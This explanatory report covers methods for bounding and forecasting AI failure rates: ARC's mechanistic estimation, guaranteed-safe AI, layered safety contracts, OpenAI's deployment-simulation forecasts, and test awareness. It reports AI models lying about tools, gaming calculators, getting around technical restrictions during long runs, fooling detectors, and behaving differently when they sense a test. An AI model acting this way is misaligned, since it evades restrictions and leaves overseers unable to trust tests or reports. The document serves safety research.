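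They compared the mean squared errors of their algorithms and of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the right answers. On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, their best algorithms had an error around 1,000 times lower than sampling. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. They also proved that at any fixed depth, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width, if the required precision is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they believe the result extends to others such as ReLU.

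The result for rare events is more relevant to forecasting. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that a neuron output 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes its average output the probability that its input is above 3. With N samples, plain sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(Np) for an event with a small probability p. Once p is below 1/N, the error exceeds 100%, and guessing zero would be more accurate. With about 5,700 samples, sampling is therefore useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Using similar compute, the mechanistic estimates had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. They beat every other method tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

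These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling. ARC attributes this in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* to not having seriously optimised the code.

To improve on the results for deep networks, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest in May 2026. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The rules allow both sampling and mechanistic methods, but it is hard to tell from published work which perform better. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

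### What the error statement means

A confidence bound relies on the testers drawing inputs at random, so it applies to any network. The theorem of Wu and colleagues instead limits the mean squared error across networks with randomly drawn weights. If the root mean squared error is ε, at most 1% of such networks can have an error above 10ε. But this gives no error margin for a trained network, because training doesn't draw weights that way.

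The estimate isn't sound either, because an undiscovered connection can make it too high or too low. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a more modest requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that further arguments would raise its estimate by 10% on average, it should raise the estimate now. Meeting this requirement would remove predictable bias, but it wouldn't limit the size of the error. In the password example, 1 in a million was a reasonable estimate before anyone found the shared neuron, but it was 500 times too low.

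In practice, the only available error margin is a track record on networks where sampling can establish the true value. Wu and colleagues' figure of 30% is one such record, but it covers only random networks. The 2024 test covers small trained language models, on which importance sampling did better. Neither record is a direct check on estimates for events too rare to sample.

ARC hopes eventually to offer a guarantee for trained networks by building the explanation alongside the network, with an algorithm that takes about as long as training. The guarantee would limit the average error over many possible training runs. The estimator would not have to verify the explanation, which ARC argues is acceptable because the guarantee already covers the algorithm that produces it. The error for a single finished model could still exceed that limit, and a developer with only that model would have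 no separate way to find out.

### Dependence that the estimator misses

Small dependences between signals can greatly change the rate of a rare event. Suppose a failure occurs when the sum of 100 signals exceeds 5, and each signal follows a bell curve with mean 0. If the signals were independent, the sum would have a standard deviation of 1 and the failure rate would be about 3 in ten million. If every pair of signals instead has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the sum almost doubles and the failure rate is about 2 in 10,000, nearly 700 times higher.

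Tracking every covariance would catch this, but would miss a dependence that appears only when three signals are considered together. Suppose two signals each fire half the time, independently, and a third fires exactly when both or neither of them fire. Any two of the three are independent, so the covariances between them are all zero, and covariance propagation gives a probability of 1/8 that all three fire. The true probability is 1/4. If a failure required ten separate groups like this to fire at once, the estimate would be about 1,000 times too low.

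ARC accepts that the main difficulty with trained networks is that training can make particular higher-order relationships very important. In a random network, these relationships are mostly small enough to ignore. ARC proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which relationships to track and updating that advice at every training step. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a whole network.

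*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises the related objection that some of what happens inside a network can't and shouldn't be explained, which leaves the problem of deciding what an explanation should include. Someone who had recently returned to ARC replied in a comment that ARC's answers to most of these questions were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

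### Defining the catastrophe and the inputs

With sampling, researchers can use real conversations and ask people to label the answers. A mechanistic estimator needs both the input distribution and the target behaviour in a form it can analyse mathematically. Putting the behaviour in that form is straightforward for "the next token is X" but very hard for "this answer helps someone build a weapon".

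ARC would handle the target behaviour by building the catastrophe detector out of AI models and analysing it together with the model under test. But a model more capable than the detector might find ways to fool it. To guard against this, ARC would explain why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, then treat an input as suspect if the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. ARC acknowledges that many details remain open.

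ARC suggests representing the inputs with a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples. The estimate would then describe the inputs this model generates, so it would still depend on the same-distribution assumption. Wu and colleagues list distributions known only through collected data as an open problem.

### From random networks to trained ones

A network 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, while the largest language models have trillions. This difference in size is probably a smaller problem than the lack of training, since the theory is better suited to wide networks. A random network has learned nothing, so its rare outputs have none of the structure that would make a trained model leak a secret. By the end of 2025, the closest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had come to handling trained networks was an incomplete algorithm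 for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Even very small trained models remain a challenge. ARC describes the models in its *AlgZoo* collection, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as uninterpreted.

ARC replies that every network starts out random, so random networks are the natural place to begin. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the explanation after each training step as the inductive step.

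In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that he can find out how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a set of maths problems only by running it, and that predicting this from its internals seems out of reach for now. He thinks it very likely that every such behaviour has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds to the other claim he needs, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he says, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

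## The case for building systems whose risk can be bounded

Rice's theorem rules out a method that correctly judges the behaviour of every program, but engineers choose which programs to build. Some researchers therefore want to restrict AI systems to designs whose risk can be reliably bounded. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

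### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three parts:

1. The world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world if the AI gave a particular output.
2. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
3. The verifier checks whether the AI, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

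One example is an AI that designs DNA sequences. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification excludes sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier has to confirm that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit before anyone synthesises it.

The AI that proposes the sequences can remain a black box, because the verifier blocks any output it cannot approve. People do need to understand the world model, which may be much simpler than the AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

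Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, and ordinary tests and automated attacks rank low. A strong guarantee requires at least an estimate of how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked, and preferably a sound upper bound on the failure rate or a formal proof. Proofs are hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check them, so even an untrusted AI could write them.

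### What a proof says about the real world

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the verifier does more computation. The estimate is weaker than a sound bound because it may still be too low when the computation stops.

Even a proof gives only a probability about the real world, since the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that someone has proved safe will really be safe with a probability of at least

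(1 − ε)^n

If each step of a 1,000-step plan has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that no step fails is 99.9%. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, it drops to 37%.

### The most worrying theory that is still plausible

Instead of relying on one world model, a system can keep many and act cautiously while it is unsure which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member. The highest risk that any member predicts cannot be lower than the true risk, but in a large committee someone will nearly always predict disaster. So the method ignores theories that the data have made implausible:

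1. Give each theory a prior probability.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's probability by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. List the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
4. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Block the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

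The theorem concerns the true theory's prior probability, P(true), and a chosen error probability δ, such as 5%. If α < δ × P(true), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the remaining theories

for every action and at every time.

The proof relies on the data coming from the true theory, which means they rarely count heavily against it. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his stake by 20. By the same mathematics, the true theory's probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list in step 3, so the highest prediction from the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

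The bound covers all times at once, so unlike the sampling bounds, it needs no correction for repeated checks. It also holds if the observations depend on one another or their distribution changes. In place of the same-distribution assumption, it requires that the true theory is on the list, that α is small enough for that theory's prior, and that the probabilities are calculated exactly. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data that doesn't depend on the size of the prior, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

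### Two theories with numbers

Suppose theory A is true but has a prior of 10%, while theory B has 90%. Under A, a sensor's first reading has a 5% chance of being high, while under B it is certain to be high. Both theories give the same predictions for every later reading. With δ at 5%, α must be below 0.5%, so the developer sets it at 0.4%.

Usually the first reading is low, which refutes B. But 5% of the time it is high, and A's probability falls to

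(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.55%

A's probability then stays at 0.55%, because later readings cannot distinguish the theories. Now suppose A gives some action a 30% chance of causing harm and B gives it 0.1%. An average weighted by the theories' probabilities would put the risk below 0.3%, more than a hundred times too low. The cautious method keeps A, since 0.55% is above the 0.4% cutoff, and correctly puts the risk at 30%. If the developer had set α at 1%, the method would have dropped A and put the risk at 0.1%.

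The same caution is a drawback if B is the true theory. The first reading is then always high, A stays on the list at 0.55%, and the system permanently treats a nearly harmless action as having a 30% chance of harm.

### When the true theory is missing

The bound can fail if the true theory is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a forecaster who considers only two theories, both of which say the coin is biased. Suppose heads causes harm, and one theory gives it a 60% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the theories start out equally probable and tails comes up 12 more times than heads, the 60% theory's probability drops below 1%. With α at 1%, the method discards that theory and reports a risk of at most 40%, when the true risk is 50%. More data does not solve this, because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the forecaster repeatedly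 becomes almost certain of one wrong theory and then of the other.

Even when the list of theories includes the true one, the method can be too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent choosing among ten slot-machine levers. The rewards depended on ten unknown binary values, giving 1,024 equally likely theories, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged the theories' predictions.

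With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 1 in 20,000 for the theorem to give 95% confidence, and the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 1 in 1,000. The guarantee therefore applies only at the low, cautious end of α's range.

### The programme in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents as a possibly safer path than AI agents. Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, making predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and LawZero wants to use it to monitor and block the actions of other AI systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to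 AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had produced a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for this use.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million (about US$216 million), as The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The money will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This is a large sum for safety research, but the system it funds is still in development.

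### Contracts between the layers of an agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose bounding the risk from an AI agent by dividing its safety checks into layers (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, May 2026). Each layer has a contract under which it guarantees a stated property with a certain probability if a stated assumption holds. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it.

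1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that disturbs residents during rest hours or takes a camera through a bathroom.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to check that conditions are ones for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
3. The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when someone steps in front of it and limits the force of its arm.

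Each layer relies on the guarantee of the layer before it. Bensalem and colleagues argue that any design needs at least three stages, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. But they count a single program that makes the checks in sequence as three hidden layers, so the claim is partly a matter of definition.

For illustration, they suppose that the layers meet their guarantees 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so all three guarantees hold at least 77% of the time, however the failures are related. To get an exact figure, testers can measure the second layer only on plans that pass the first, and the third only on cases that pass both:

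P(all hold) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given both) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 86%

The later figures are higher than before because Bensalem and colleagues assume the first layer removes some plans that would have caused problems later. If the second figure were 90% instead of 94%, the total would be 82%.

### What dependence does to the total

The effect of dependence depends on whether safety requires every layer to work or only one of them. The table uses the same individual failure rates throughout:

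| Relation between failures | All three layers hold | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 77% | 0% |
| Independent | 78.7% | 0.04% |
| Coincide as much as possible | 90% | 5% |

In the robot example, any layer's failure counts as unsafe, so the risk is lower if failures coincide. In backup systems, harm occurs only if every layer fails, so coinciding failures make it much more likely, and someone who wrongly assumes independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 125. Layers that use the same language model are likely to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models, but note that leading models share much of their training data.

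The paper presents one of its formulas as a lower limit on safety, but it is an upper limit because it adds back the joint failures of all three pairs of layers. If each pair fails together 2% of the time and all three layers fail together 0.4% of the time, the formula gives 83%, while the exact value is 82.6%. Adding back only two of the pairs gives a valid lower limit of 81%.

Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues point out that standard statistics do not apply to the successive steps of an agent's run, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Testers can partly avoid this problem by counting each complete, independently drawn task as one test, but they would still have to assume that the tasks come from the same distribution.

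### If the model or the specification is wrong

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This second argument suggests that a neural network could contain such a model, but verification requires a model that people can check.

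Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A narrow range may leave out what someone actually does, but a wide one may leave the AI with almost no permitted actions. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a backup ready to take over. A self-driving car, for example, needs a way to stop safely if its main controller is disabled.

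A specification can also be wrong. Engineers can define "the car must not hit anyone" fairly precisely, but "the chatbot must not give harmful advice" is harder to define, because whether advice is harmful may depend on details of the user's life. An AI that searches hard for outputs that satisfy a flawed definition may find harmful ones that the definition allows.

Bengio and colleagues would treat different interpretations of harm as different theories. For example, one theory might count harm that occurs, and another only harm that someone records. As long as the records are accurate, the data cannot distinguish these theories, so a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can block the first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over committing to one definition, but it works only if at least one of the theories defines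 harm adequately.

### Loose margins and reluctant developers

The most serious objection is that the margin may be too loose to use. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, 95% confidence requires α to be below 5 × 10^−8, so the margin has to account for some extremely unlikely theories. A common prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Under that prior, a 1,000-bit theory has a prior probability of about 10^−301, and a realistic theory of the world would be far longer.

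Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions to make the system less cautious, and that neural networks could approximate the calculations. But the theorem does not cover these approximations unless someone bounds their errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution and approximation error as open problems.

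Developers may also prefer systems with fewer restrictions. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking every action. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that costs would fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for new systems, but must repeat most tests for each new model. They add that regulators already demand rigorous safety evidence for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that rival companies or countries could check a proof without trusting each other.

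These replies are most convincing for narrow tasks, such as stopping a DNA synthesiser from making listed pathogens, where a regulator could write the specification today. A regulator could demand a bound on the probability that a general-purpose assistant causes harm, but nobody yet has a formal definition of harm that would make the demand precise.

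## Whether test results carry over to deployment

A bound on a failure rate assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, which is rarely exactly true after a release. Users bring new requests, partly because the new model can do things the old one could not. A test result still bounds the failure rate in deployment if someone can say how much the mix of uses will change.

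### How far a bound stretches

Suppose no use is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing. Replacing each deployment share by w times the test share can only make the sum larger, so

deployment failure rate ≤ w × test failure rate

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the test failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If w is 20, meaning that no query is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit in deployment is 60 in 10,000. The true rate gets that high only if all the failures fall on queries that became 20 times more common. Ordinary changes in use are unlikely to cause this, but people sharing a successful attack can. To bring the limit back to 3 in 10,000, the developer would need 200,000 clean tests.

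A kind of use that never occurs in the tests has no finite w. Such uses might all fail, so if they make up a share u of deployment, the limit becomes w × test failure rate + u. If u is 1%, the limit rises from 0.6% to 1.6%, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

### Reweighting and conformal prediction

A developer who knows how common each kind of use will be can reweight the test results to match, rather than assume the worst. Suppose 90% of the tests are chats, which fail once in 10,000 uses, and 10% are coding tasks, which fail once in 1,000. The average failure rate over the tests is 1.9 in 10,000. If uses after release are half coding tasks and half chats, each coding test should count five times (50% divided by 10%) and each chat 0.56 times (50% divided by 90%). This gives the correct rate of 5.5 in 10,000. The uneven weights also make the estimate noisier, so 10,000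 tests give an estimate only about as precise as 3,600 tests drawn from deployment would.

Reweighting helps less when the tests produce no failures to weight. If all 9,000 chats and all 1,000 coding tasks pass, any remaining risk could lie entirely in the coding tasks. The 95% limit is then 15 in 10,000, the same as the worst case for w = 5. The method also assumes that coding tasks after release resemble the ones in the tests.

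Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next case rather than about a rate. Suppose a grader has scored 999 answers for harmfulness. If the next answer comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th lowest of the old scores. This holds whatever the distribution of scores.

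If w is 20, that 1% can become 20%. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting the old cases, but this again requires knowing how common each kind of use will be. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès later proposed raising the threshold after each score that exceeds it and lowering it slightly after each score that doesn't. This keeps the long-run share of scores above the threshold near the target however the inputs change. The method requires observed outcomes, so it can help with monitoring after release but not with forecasting before it.

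Before release, a developer has no deployment data to estimate w from. It can guess from earlier launches how features such as the share of coding tasks will change, but only if those features were recorded. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits among the things that can change the mix. The developer can instead test on inputs so close to real use that w should stay near 1.

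### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation takes this approach. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from conversations with the previous model and had the new model write only the next reply to each. Another OpenAI model graded the replies for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They exclude conversations with attached files, use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and all conversations from business customers or from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

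The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes.

### The forecasts against the outcomes

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in its safety reports, and it covers only disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Across the three forecast releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on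 extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

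The table shows some of those rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
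| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling of lies about tools from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed that increase, but would have come much closer than the simulation on fabricated facts. For calculator hacking, the simulation implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate tripled.

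The team had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual counts. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, against a threshold of 0.05). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation did better on 8 of these. But the no-change forecast is by definition off by at least that factor for such behaviours, and nobody knows before release which ones will change that much.

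After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their inputs, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. Before the corrections, the p-value against the no-change forecast was 0.20. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting exact rates also shrank, with the p-value rising from 0.006 to 0.047, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

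### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

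The first two rates on the right come from simulations of GPT-5.4, so the first ratio isolates the change in conversations. The second ratio compares a simulation with real use on the same conversations, so it isolates the simulation's errors. The two effects can cancel. For example, if new conversations double the actual rate and the simulation overestimates the rate by a factor of two, the forecast will match the actual rate.

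For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause is software that generated replies differently from the live product, which the team says it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. Using only the most recent conversations might also reduce the error due to users.

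But Williams and colleagues warn that results from such closely related models are not evidence about one that suddenly gains new abilities or tools.

### The rarity floor

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it, which would mean using the methods for rare failures and relying on their assumptions.

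The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to count. The team searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. This supports the claim that no new kind occurs more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, provided that the search catches everything that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. The only evidence that such a search works before release is retrospective, from a simulation of GPT-5.1 in which it would have found calculator hacking.

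### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The average error with 100,000 of these conversations was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons.

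The errors are largest where the public chats differ most from current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the same test on five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six behaviours most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the public chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In the bound, w is very large for uses that involve tools, and reweighting the chats cannot help if almost none of them involve tools.

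### Tools that another model imitates

Replayed chats look like real use, at least to another model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files, query databases and send network requests, and those systems have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

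Realism was tested by asking a judge model to tell a real continuation of a coding task from a simulated one. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's safety report for the later model GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rate of 42%, using a newer model as the judge. The report also contains some evidence that agent forecasts can work. The replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

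A model can still recognise a simulation from its artificial responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Given chance variation alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

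Only some of this awareness comes from the imitation. Tool errors and unexpected file changes seem to prompt models to mention tests even in real use, according to a reply to the forum post in which Williams and colleagues presented their work. But the imitation adds cues too. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on how it measures alignment that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial and influence what the model does. It expects models to get better at noticing such inconsistencies, so a simulation realistic enough for one model needs to be checked against live use again for the next.

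### Why long runs are harder to forecast

Some agents now work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such work and used by a limited group inside the company. The model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, including getting around technical restrictions, and OpenAI paused access to it.

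A long run gives a model more chances to fail, especially if the model is persistent. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a restriction, a test that stops after one attempt gives a rate of 1%, while a model that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the risk per step may rise during a run.

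Small faults in a simulation multiply too. Suppose that at every step, no tool response is more than 1% more likely in deployment than in the simulation. The largest possible w for a whole run of n steps is then

1.01^n

This is about 20 after 300 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Real mismatches will often cancel instead of compounding, but the bound becomes useless long before the end of a run that lasts days. Replays partly avoid this problem by starting from a fixed point in an old run and generating only the final turn. But the model then starts from a situation that earlier models created, and a more persistent model might never have reached that situation or might have left it much earlier.

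Grading is also harder, because the grader has to judge the run as a whole. OpenAI describes runs in which each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something the user would not have approved. Each test may also take days, so few can be run, and with few tests the upper limit on the failure rate stays high.

OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed, and argues that tests should match real runs in mix and length. It also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay. If a failure recurs in 30% of replays, nine consecutive replays without it are needed to show with 95% confidence that anything has changed.

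OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should begin with a limited, monitored release. Such a release also helps with forecasting, because it provides real data on how often people use the model for different purposes. These data are most informative if later users resemble the first ones, so data from a company's own researchers, who are an unusual group, may be less useful.

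### What a factor of two permits

For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. That is accurate enough for a decision with a wide margin for error. For example, the forecast for hateful replies was 25 per 100,000. If a developer could tolerate 1,000 per 100,000, even an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would put the rate at about 525, still within the limit. If the limit were 30, the forecast would have supported release, but the actual rate of 39 would have exceeded the limit.

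Doubling a forecast does not give an upper limit, because all five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. Conformal prediction can set a limit from past errors by estimating how likely the next error is to exceed them all. It is safer to count launches than forecasts, because forecasts for the same launch share a simulation and a set of users. If the next launch is no different in kind from the three in the record, there is a 1 in 4 chance that its worst error will be larger than any so far. Counting the 60 past forecasts separately would put the chance for the next forecast at only 1 in 61.

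Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 launches using the same method. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes, and the launch therefore added nothing to the record.

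## What outside testing cannot show about a system that can detect tests

If a model can tell a test from real use, a confidence bound on its failure rate can mislead even when the developer draws test cases fairly, grades them correctly and calculates the bound without error. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under test is below 3 in 10,000. But if the model acts differently when it sees no sign of a test, its failure rate in deployment could be almost anything. More tests of the same kind only tighten the bound on the rate under test.

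This can happen without any intent to deceive. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulated agent that must reach a goal without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around a bridge, but only half the deployment layouts do. One version of the agent has learned to steer by the guardrails and fails without them. Another saves steps by taking a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails, because that suggests the layout is not a test. Both versions pass every test, which puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 0.3%, but both could fail in up to half of the deployment layouts.

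Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The mathematics below is the same whether the model has this awareness or merely responds to some accidental feature of the test.

### How far the two rates can differ

Suppose a system labels every situation "test" or "real use", then behaves well if the label is "test" and fails otherwise. If it labels 80% of tests as "test" (its hit rate) and 10% of real uses as "test" (its false-alarm rate), it will fail in 20% of tests and 90% of real uses. The gap between these failure rates is 70 percentage points, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

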